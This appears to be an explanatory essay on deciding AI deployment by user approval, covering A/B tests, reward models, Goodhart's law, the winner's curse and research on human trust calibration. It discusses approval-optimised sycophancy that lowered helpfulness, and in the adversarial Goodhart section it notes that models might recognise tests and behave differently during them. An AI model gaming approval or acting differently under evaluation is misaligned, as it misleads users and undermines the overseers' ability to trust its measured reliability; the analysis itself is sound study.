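# When user confidence decides whether an AI system is deployed: selection for looking reliable

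## What it means for user confidence to decide deployment

Many organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide whether to deploy one partly by letting people try it and seeing whether they like it. A *confidence gate* is a rule that a system goes into use if enough of its users, or of the people testing it for them, approve of it or trust it. Some organisations write this rule into a release procedure with a numerical threshold. In others, it is only managers' habit of approving systems that get good feedback.

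User confidence can decide deployment in several ways. A developer may run a live A/B test, giving a new version to a small share of its users before full release and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. A developer may also consult a public preference ranking such as LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A company that buys a system for its staff may run a pilot and accept the system if the staff approve it. A doctor or an engineer may agree or decline to use a tool their employer provides. A person with a monthly subscription decides each month whether to keep using the system.

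One release can meet more than one of these. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which announced a new chatbot model, describes two weeks of quietly sending live traffic to early versions. In blind comparisons, users preferred the new model to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. The announcement also cites first place in LMArena's text ranking as evidence of quality. It gives no threshold below which xAI would have held the model back, so it is uncertain how much the votes influenced the decision to release it.

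Few developers decide whether to deploy a model on user approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that came before an A/B test of a new ChatGPT model: standard test sets, hands-on trials by in-house experts and safety evaluations. How much user approval counts becomes clear when such evidence conflicts, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update because of positive user signals.

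### Trust, trustworthiness and approval

Discussions of "trusted AI" easily confuse a state of the user, a property of the system and a signal that a developer can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. Engineers make much the same distinction. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the user's willingness to use a system's results in a decision, and trustworthiness as how the system functions for a particular task and a particular user's needs. For example, a model good enough for a curious student of nuclear science may be unfit for an analyst working on nonproliferation.

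Trustworthiness in this sense includes security, bias and transparency. The most important part for a confidence gate is *reliability*, which is how often the system does its task correctly in real use, judged by evidence independent of the user's impression.

A deployment decision based on user confidence can be wrong even when that confidence is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust may be justified, in the sense of resting on good evidence, even if the trusted party is not trustworthy. A user who asks a chatbot twenty easy questions and gets twenty right answers has fair grounds for confidence, but may be wrong about how it handles a hard one.

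*Approval* is any favourable signal that counts towards deployment, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a vote, a sign-off or continued use. It need not express trust. An employee may keep using a system they distrust because the employer pays for no other. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies received one. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often gave them to end a conversation warmly, which makes many of them closer to a goodbye than to a judgement that the reply was correct.

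Adding such signals together also hides what users trust the system to do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, objects to opinion polls about trust because they discard the judgement people use in placing trust. People trust a talkative friend to keep a conversation going but not to keep a secret. An overall approval rate for a chatbot has the same defect as the polls, since it counts users who trust it to write a birthday poem together with users who trust it to give a drug dose.

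### Appeal

*Appeal* is whatever raises approval without raising reliability. For example, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites research finding that students think they learn more from a lecturer who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they don't. If the lecturer's task is to get students to learn, how much they learn is the measure of reliability, and posture and eye contact are appeal in this case.

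A gate that relies on such impressions can favour one option over another that performs equally well. *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions* reports a trial that randomly assigned students either to ordinary lectures or to a "flipped" class, in which students typically study the material beforehand and use class time to work on it. Exam scores were equivalent, but the flipped section gave higher course ratings on two separate surveys and reported more learning. Students in the lecture section believed that their scores were lower, although they could check an anonymised gradebook at any time and compare themselves with the class average. A department that chose the format with the higher student ratings would have switched to flipped classes without improving its exam results.

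The same feature can be appeal in one setting and substance in another. Lambert (2025) argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods discussed below, that the style in which a model presents information is crucial to how people learn it. A numbered list improves a recipe by helping the cook follow it, but it only makes a wrong diagnosis look orderly. Whether a feature counts as appeal therefore depends on how it affects the result, which nobody can judge from the feature alone.

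### How developers measure approval and train on it

An A/B test is an experiment on live users. The developer randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, counts some reaction in each group, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Han and colleagues ran one with at least a million prompts in each group. The baseline model drew about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and a version trained to attract hearts drew about 1,280. Chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 48, so a gap of 280 is very unlikely to be luck. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person sends many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. A test like this can show very precisely which version people react to more warmly, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

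*Preference data* are records of which response people preferred out of two or more. Paid annotators produce many of these records, and ordinary users produce others when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks them to choose. Reactions to a single response, such as thumbs and hearts, can serve a similar purpose. LMArena turns its votes into ratings on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where the gap between two ratings implies an expected share of wins. Under the standard formula, the 31-point lead over the best rival that xAI called "commanding" implies winning about 54 of every 100 comparisons.

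Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in such data is often incorrect, because it is only the better of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong. Factors other than the text can also affect the judgement. For example, now that some models reason at length before answering, a user may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. In some fields, such as mathematics, developers can avoid the difficulty by using a program to check the results and label the correct answer as preferred, so that the data contain direct information about reliability.

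*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses preference data to change the model itself. A language model begins as a program that continues text. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of adding more text of the same sort. They then use preference data to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a response and returns a number, higher for the kinds of response that people chose. A common method fits the scores so that

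P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of people will choose A. In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Whether a response is true affects this process only to the extent that truth influenced people's choices.

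### Three routes from the gate to the system

A deployment rule based on user confidence can shape the systems in use through selection among finished candidates, training on approval signals, and developers' incentives. Meta's work with heart reactions illustrates the difference between selection and training clearly, because Han and colleagues used the same signal for both.

To select among versions of the chatbot, the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten successive versions, and the averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often replies received hearts. A developer can therefore use the score to block an unpopular release before any user sees it. This selection determines which versions are released without changing the versions themselves. The researchers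 recommended combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

For training, they made the same predicted heart rate part of the reward. They compared three models that differed only in whether the weight on hearts was zero, moderate or strong. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the strong one, while the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so these figures don't measure a loss of reliability, but they do show one form of approval rising while another fell. Training is also a much stronger force than selection. A gate that chooses among ten versions is limited to those ten, whereas this training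 ran for roughly 10,000 steps and produced models that would not otherwise have existed.

Incentives act earlier, by influencing what developers build and measure. If votes or renewals determine which product survives, a team with limited time has reason to work on whatever increases them. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it was correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. xAI wrote that it had optimised its model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It also reported work on reducing factual errors, so commercial pressure does not necessarily favour only charm. This route is the hardest of the three to document because developers' reasons seldom appear in the data.

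In some products, training on users' reactions and choosing which model to deploy are nearly one process. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and retrains the model on them. Cursor then checks the model against test suites and releases it again, as often as every five hours. One measure the paper reports is whether the model's edits stay in the user's code. This is probably a better indicator of reliability than a heart reaction, since programmers have reason to remove code that fails.

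### The question, and where it matters most

Suppose that each candidate system has a reliability R and an approval score A, and that the developer deploys every candidate whose approval reaches a threshold t. The effect of selection on reliability is then

E[R | A ≥ t] − E[R],

the average reliability of the systems that pass, minus the average of all those on offer. If the difference is positive the gate raises reliability, and if it is negative the gate lowers it. With two equally effective teaching formats it is zero. The sign depends on how closely users' impressions follow reliability, on how much the candidates differ in appeal, and on whether they gain appeal at reliability's expense. Training and incentives complicate the sum because they change the pool, and with it E[R]. A gate might pick the better half of a pool that it has itself made worse.

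There is a serious case for a positive answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users trying to get things done are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is by definition better. Much depends on whether the reward does capture what users want. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but that optimising heavily for hearts reduced helpfulness. A signal that is informative about existing systems can become less so once developers optimise for it.

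Letting user confidence decide deployment can also keep good systems out of use. A reliable system with a dull manner may never reach the people it would have helped. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes both the preventable harm from trusting too much and the benefits people lose by trusting too little.

User approval deserves the most weight where people can recognise a good result. Lambert says a core reason preference data work is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This holds for a program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a summary of a long contract that the client will never read. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks from delegated ones. In cooperative tasks, such as decision support, the user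 can decide case by case whether to rely on the system. In delegated tasks, such as autonomous driving, the user must trust the system as a whole or not at all. Coding agents are moving toward delegation. Jackson and colleagues expect them to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They hope this will make feedback clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome, but that depends on whether the user can tell if the outcome is right.

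Medicine offers an example of what users may approve of when they cannot judge whether something works. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, doctors treating upper respiratory infections had higher odds of a five-star rating when they prescribed an antibiotic or another drug. In *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes*, Cziner, Park and colleagues (2023) found that across 2,710 urgent-care visits, prescribing affected satisfaction only among patients who arrived with medium to high expectations of needing antibiotics. Both studies are observational, and differences in how sick patients were may have affected the ratings. Still, a clinic that kept its best-rated doctors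 would probably favour those who prescribed to patients who expected it, whether or not the drug helped.

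## What choosing the most approved system does to reliability

A simple model shows what decides whether the best-liked system is also more reliable than the rest. Suppose that each candidate's approval score is a sum:

A = R + S + ε

R is reliability, S is appeal, and ε is noise from who happened to test the system and what they asked it. All three are in units of approval, so one more unit of R raises a system's approval by one unit if nothing else changes. If S has twice the spread of R, differences in appeal move the ratings twice as much as differences in reliability do. This might be because the candidates vary greatly in appeal, or because users seldom notice mistakes.

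### The reliability of the winner

Suppose a developer draws n candidates independently from the same pool and deploys the one with the highest A. Suppose also that R, S and the noise ε follow normal distributions (bell curves), and that ε is independent of R and S.

A candidate whose approval is one unit above average is then, on average, Cov(R, A)/Var(A) units above average in reliability. The covariance, Cov(R, A), measures how far reliability and approval rise and fall together. The variance, Var(A), is the square of the standard deviation sd(A), the usual measure of spread. The winner's approval exceeds the average by sd(A) × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

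E[R of the winner] − E[R] = Cov(R, A)/sd(A) × m(n).

The multiplier m(n) rises slowly, from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula also applies to a pass mark if m(n) is replaced with the average standardised approval of the systems that pass. That average is 1.27 when the top quarter pass and 2.06 when only the top 5% pass.

Animal and plant breeders have long used this formula. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selective breeding, derives it for a breeder who selects on one trait to improve another. In its best-known special case, the breeder's equation, the improvement in the next generation equals the advantage of the selected parents multiplied by heritability, the fraction of that advantage that passes to their offspring. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk selects partly for good genes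 and partly for good pasture, just as a developer who chooses by approval selects partly for reliability and partly for appeal.

The chapter also gives a more general result, the Robertson–Price identity, which doesn't need bell curves. Selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which for an animal is its number of offspring divided by the average number. For a gate, this becomes

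E[R | A ≥ t] − E[R] = Cov(R, pass)/P(pass),

where "pass" is 1 for a system that passes and 0 for one that fails. Whatever the distributions, then, a gate raises average reliability if reliable systems are more likely to pass, and lowers it if they are less likely to.

### Ten candidates

With ten candidates, no noise, sd(R) = 1 and sd(S) = 2, sd(A) is √5, or about 2.24, if reliability and appeal are independent. The winner's expected reliability is then 0.69 above average, and its expected appeal is 2.75 above average. If the developer could measure reliability directly and chose on that alone, the winner's expected reliability would be 1.54 above average.

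Choosing by approval therefore captures about 45% of the available gain, equal to the correlation between R and A in this example. Directly testing the reliability of only three candidates would do better, with an expected gain of 0.85. If the candidates answer 80% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the most approved of ten would answer about 82% correctly and the most reliable nearly 85%.

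The result changes if reliable systems tend to be more or less appealing than others. The table varies only the correlation between R and S, with the same ten candidates and spreads as before.

| Correlation of reliability with appeal | Winner's reliability, relative to average | Winner's appeal, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.99 | +2.84 |
| 0 | +0.69 | +2.75 |
| −0.3 | +0.32 | +2.68 |
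| −0.5 | 0 | +2.67 |
| −0.6 | −0.19 | +2.67 |
| −0.8 | −0.69 | +2.75 |

The winner is about equally charming in every row, so the developer can't infer from its charm which row applies. Adding candidates strengthens whichever effect is present. With a thousand candidates instead of ten, the winner's reliability would be about 1.45 above average in the independent case and 0.40 below average at a correlation of −0.6.

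### When selection lowers reliability

Since the noise is independent of reliability, Cov(R, A) equals Var(R) + Cov(R, S). Selection by approval therefore lowers reliability only if Cov(R, S) is below −Var(R). This means that each extra unit of reliability comes, on average, with a loss of more than one unit of appeal, so more reliable systems are less popular. Otherwise selection raises reliability, though perhaps very inefficiently.

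This condition requires more than a trade-off between R and S. Their correlation must be below −sd(R)/sd(S), which is −0.5 in the example. If appeal varies less than reliability, that bound is below −1, so no correlation can satisfy the condition.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the same sum, but call its parts a goal and a discrepancy, which may be correlated. They find that when both are normally distributed, pushing the measure ever higher also pushes the goal ever higher, an outcome they call benign. But they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In the example, the goal varies half as much as the discrepancy, so their result doesn't apply.

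Among systems from different developers, reliability and appeal probably go together, since money and skill improve both. Such a strong trade-off is more plausible among versions from one team, where work on tone takes effort away from accuracy. Meta's chatbots trained on users' heart reactions may be an example.

Earlier approval gates can also create a negative correlation between charm and reliability, because among systems that only just passed, the more charming ones needed less reliability to do so. In the normal model, this correlation alone can't make a second gate harmful, because screening on A doesn't change the average reliability at each level of A.

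### Noise, appeal and the winner's curse

Noise and appeal both make approval a weaker guide to reliability, but more testing reduces only the noise. In the independent case, if each tester's rating also contains noise with a standard deviation of 5, the winner's expected reliability is 0.28 above average with one tester per candidate and 0.63 above average with 25. No number of testers can raise it above 0.69, so the developer has to measure something other than approval to get closer to 1.54.

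Breeders face the same limit when they select on repeated measurements. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes a trait for which a tenth of the variation is heritable and another tenth comes from lasting effects that aren't inherited, such as good soil around a tree. In a simulated set of twenty individuals, selecting on the average of five measurements instead of one raises the expected response from 1.12 to 1.50. Even with endless measurements, the correlation between an individual's average and its heritable value would reach only about 0.71, because the good soil affects every measurement of the tree.

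Noise also makes the chosen system look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect is also called the "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures. It is largest when the options are nearly equal, as successive versions of one chatbot may be.

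In the example with 25 testers, the winner's approval is 3.77 above average. A fresh panel would score it about 3.14 above average, of which 0.63 comes from reliability and 2.51 from appeal. The second test removes the error from luck, about 0.63, but leaves the larger error from appeal, so the second score does not prove quality. Fresh testers correct for tastes peculiar to the first panel, such as a fondness for jokes, but not for tastes that most users share.

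Correcting the scores statistically may not change which system is chosen either. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one, notes that both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the group average and pulls noisier estimates further. If all the candidates' tests were equally noisy, this would leave the winner in place and only lower expectations of it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a correction for the winner's curse to language-model leaderboards.

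Hu and Tang (2026) measured the winner's curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). In each round, a language model proposed four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a small test set. After many rounds, the final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The tests checked whether answers were correct, so the gap came from luck and the reuse of questions, not from human taste.

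The model separates errors specific to one candidate from an error that all candidates share because they are compared with the same current version on the same questions. If the current version happens to do badly on those questions, every candidate looks good by comparison. An A/B test has the same weakness when the group using the old version happens to have poor results that week.

### Repeated attempts at a pass mark

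Many deployment tests have a pass mark and allow a developer more than one attempt. Suppose a bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Suppose that half the candidates are good and pass the test 90% of the time, while the other half are bad and pass 10% of the time. With one attempt each, bad systems make up 10% of those that pass. With up to ten attempts each, they make up 39%, compared with 50% of the original pool. To keep a bad candidate's overall chance of passing at 10% across ten attempts, the developer would need a test strict enough that a bad candidate passes each attempt only about 1% of the time, and good candidates would fail that test more often too.

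If a system fails because most users dislike its manner, repeating the test with new users won't help it much. But a developer who adjusts the manner between attempts draws a new value of S each time, and eventually one version may be charming enough to pass with R unchanged. Trying many variants on a public ranking, as developers have done on Chatbot Arena, combines this effect with chance variation in the votes.

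A long series of small updates also gives harmful changes many chances to pass a test by luck. Hu and Tang consider a change that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the test. It looks better about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard error. If every proposed change is slightly harmful and each faces a fresh test, performance gradually declines even though every accepted change shows a measured improvement. The bar for accepting a change should therefore be higher when most proposals are harmful, when the test is noisy and when the candidates differ little from one another.

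The experiments give more support to the premise that most proposals are not improvements than to the predicted decline in performance. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the version they would have replaced. Performance fell in exploratory runs, but not in the runs that Hu and Tang had registered in advance. One possible reason is that these loops reused the same test questions. A current version that owed its place partly to luck had an inflated score on those questions, which made it harder to replace. Over whole runs, stricter acceptance rules did not beat keeping whichever version scored better, so stricter rules are less certain to help than the theory for a single decision suggests.

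### Goodhart's law, for passive and adaptive candidates

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. Two of them, regressional and extremal, require only that someone selects among the candidates.

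The effect in the model above is called regressional Goodhart. Selecting on A also selects on whatever makes A differ from R, and this happens whenever a measure is imperfect. In the simplest case, where errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the system with the highest score is still the best available policy, but it is a mistake to treat that score as an accurate estimate of R.

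Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks its goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. User testing could fail similarly. Once every candidate answers the testers' questions correctly, the testers can't see further differences in reliability, and the remaining differences in approval come from appeal and noise. A low pass mark might then screen out bad systems quite well, but raising it would mostly select for appeal.

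Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a system instead of only choosing between systems. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, so that optimising against that model produces longer answers that are no better. A developer who lengthens a chatbot's answers because users rated long ones highly makes the same mistake without a reward model. This can happen even if the chatbot has no information about the gate.

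Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goal. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a product team whose bonus depends on thumbs-ups could have its chatbot ask for them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler form, in which the other party learns the measure and then chooses what to put forward. For example, a vendor could submit only versions in which charm goes with higher subscription sales. A buyer who chose the most approved version would then serve the vendor's sales target.

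The model itself could also adapt, if it can recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its findings because the models of 2022 were too weak to carry out such strategies, and it warned that more capable models might break the patterns it measured. That is a reason to check its results before extending them to today's far more capable models.

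Adaptation does more damage than passive error because it lowers the pool's average reliability and may also make the correlation between R and S more negative. A gate that was only inefficient for the old pool can then become harmful for the new one.

### Very high scores and heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, most errors are modest but a few are enormous. This difference matters a great deal when a program searches through thousands of versions, but little when a developer compares ten.

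This is because a very high A most likely comes from both R and S being high when errors are normal, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from a single huge error and carries almost no information about R. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers fades only very slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation can turn negative. Their rough rule is that, with power-law errors, a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe only for keeping the top 14% or more.

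Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar divide as the pass mark rises. If the error is independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of whatever passes returns to the average of the original pool. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps growing. Most of the score samples they examined from two open-source reward models looked close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one was ambiguous. They add that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

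When the error depends on the goal, selection can push the goal below its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as selection tightens. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even normally distributed errors can have this effect if their spread is greatest among poor candidates. The paper studies best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one to return. If scores vary widely for bad answers but little for good ones, the highest score probably belongs to a bad answer, and a large enough N does worse than choosing at random.

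User approval could conceivably follow a similar pattern. Careful systems might earn decent ratings from everyone, while users find some careless systems tiresome and others delightful. The most approved of many systems would then probably be a careless one.

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in existing sets of answers. The failures were rare across several kinds of task and many reward models, and all of them occurred in code generation. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, one reward model was given only the answers, not the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was about six percentage points lower at N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder mostly removed the decline, so the unusual input format may have caused it, rather than the missing information alone.

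When a reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 answers, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% can therefore affect many of the answers users receive. Ordinary quality checks can miss it because it barely changes the reward model's average accuracy.

Heavy tails also make the winning score grow faster. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) analyzes the case where gains on a measure follow a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. The typical best of K attempts then grows as a power of K. With a tail exponent of 3, going from ten attempts to a thousand multiplies the typical best by more than four, while m(n) only about doubles.

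Common forms of approval, such as five-star ratings, are partly protected against this because each rating is capped, which also caps the average. Minutes of use and money spent have no such cap, so a deployment gate that counts them is probably more exposed.

### Limits of the model

The worked numbers depend on a straight-line relation between approval and reliability. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* shows that if the relation between parents and offspring is curved, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages. Likewise, if the relation between approval and reliability is curved, the Robertson–Price identity still gives the change in reliability, but a developer can no longer calculate it from a correlation and a pass rate.

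Reliability also has more than one dimension. A system may be right about common questions and wrong about rare ones, and selecting systems by user confidence can improve accuracy on common questions while worsening it on rare ones. Breeding researchers handle several traits at once by recording how each varies with the others. A trait can rise because selection favoured it or because selection favoured something that goes with it. If deployed chatbots become wordier over the years, that alone doesn't show that users like long answers.

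The model doesn't specify how large S is compared with R. Measurements of how people's confidence relates to a system's accuracy are the best guide to that. The model also treats the candidates as fixed, so its averages, spreads and correlations need to be measured again whenever developers build new candidates from the last winner or train them on the ratings.

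## How well user confidence tracks reliability

Researchers studied misplaced confidence in autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two common errors. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. When a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

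People can reject a good system for understandable reasons. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose one reading in a thousand indicates a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds for 5% of normal readings. The alarm classifies about 95% of readings correctly, but only about one in fifty of its alerts is real. An operator who judges it by those alerts may well switch it off, which would be a mistake if a missed fault is far worse than fifty interruptions.

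Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to match what a system can do. *Calibration* is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. *Functional specificity* means trusting a system for the tasks it does well and not for others, and *temporal specificity* means adjusting trust as circumstances change.

For a gate that compares candidates, resolution matters more than calibration. The best chatbot still ranks first if users overestimate every chatbot's accuracy by ten percentage points. But if they rate a chatbot that is right 95% of the time barely higher than one that is right 80% of the time, small differences in appeal can decide the order. A gate with a fixed pass mark is vulnerable to both problems, because general overconfidence also lifts bad systems over the mark.

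### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or by recording how often people accept or check the system's output. Some also ask people to estimate the system's accuracy. How often people accept wrong outputs is especially informative, because someone who accepts only right ones may already know the answers.

These measures diverge partly because trust is only one of the things that determine whether people accept or check an output. Lee and See note that workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on also affect whether people rely on it. For example, a careful clerk may check the work of a tool they trust completely.

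In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found that people's reported trust in a forecasting model can diverge from how closely they follow its forecasts. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the model. One of the five versions of the forecasts corrected the probabilities for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. People's decisions followed this version's forecasts significantly more closely than the others', but reported trust did not noticeably differ between versions, so a deployment gate based on trust ratings would not have favored any of them.

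Different questions on a questionnaire can also yield nearly the same answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each case, participants rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Adding a question about accuracy to a satisfaction survey may therefore do little to separate reliability from general liking.

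### What people can tell from a chatbot's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from its explanations alone. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned internally to its answer being right. 301 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence.

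The researchers scored both sets of probabilities in two ways. To find the calibration error, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|.

If people's confidence in a band of answers averages 90% and only 65% of those answers are right, the difference for that band is 0.25. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap* are the differences between people's results on these measures and the model's.

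| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Small GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
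| Small GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. It was only 0.02 for the small version of GPT-4o.

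The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers included an unusually large share of hard questions to cover the full range of model confidence evenly. The small version of GPT-4o answered 85% of a 5,000-question sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who reasonably expected its usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident. The hard questions explain less well why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they had to do that whatever the share of hard questions.

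The researchers varied the length and certainty of the explanations they showed to some participants. Longer explanations raised confidence without improving discrimination, which averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Certainty strongly affected confidence, which was highest when the model wrote that it was sure and lowest when it wrote that it was not. Length was therefore appeal in this experiment, and a sure tone is too, unless the model uses it only when it is more likely to be right.

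Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the tone did match the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where it already matched. The last column of the table shows that both calibration and discrimination improved. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get good scores on the same data. But GPT-3.5's average results over all the cut-offs they tried, a discrimination of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, were still better than its results with ordinary explanations.

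On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording helped them judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. They needed knowledge of their own to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

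### From single answers to whole systems

A gate compares whole systems, and averaging over many answers can reveal differences that people miss in single answers. But if people's confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal distributions with equal spread, a discrimination of 0.59 means that they are about 0.32 standard deviations more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. On average, they would be only about 0.03 standard deviations more confident in the answers of a system that is right 85% of the time than in those of one that is right 75% of the time.

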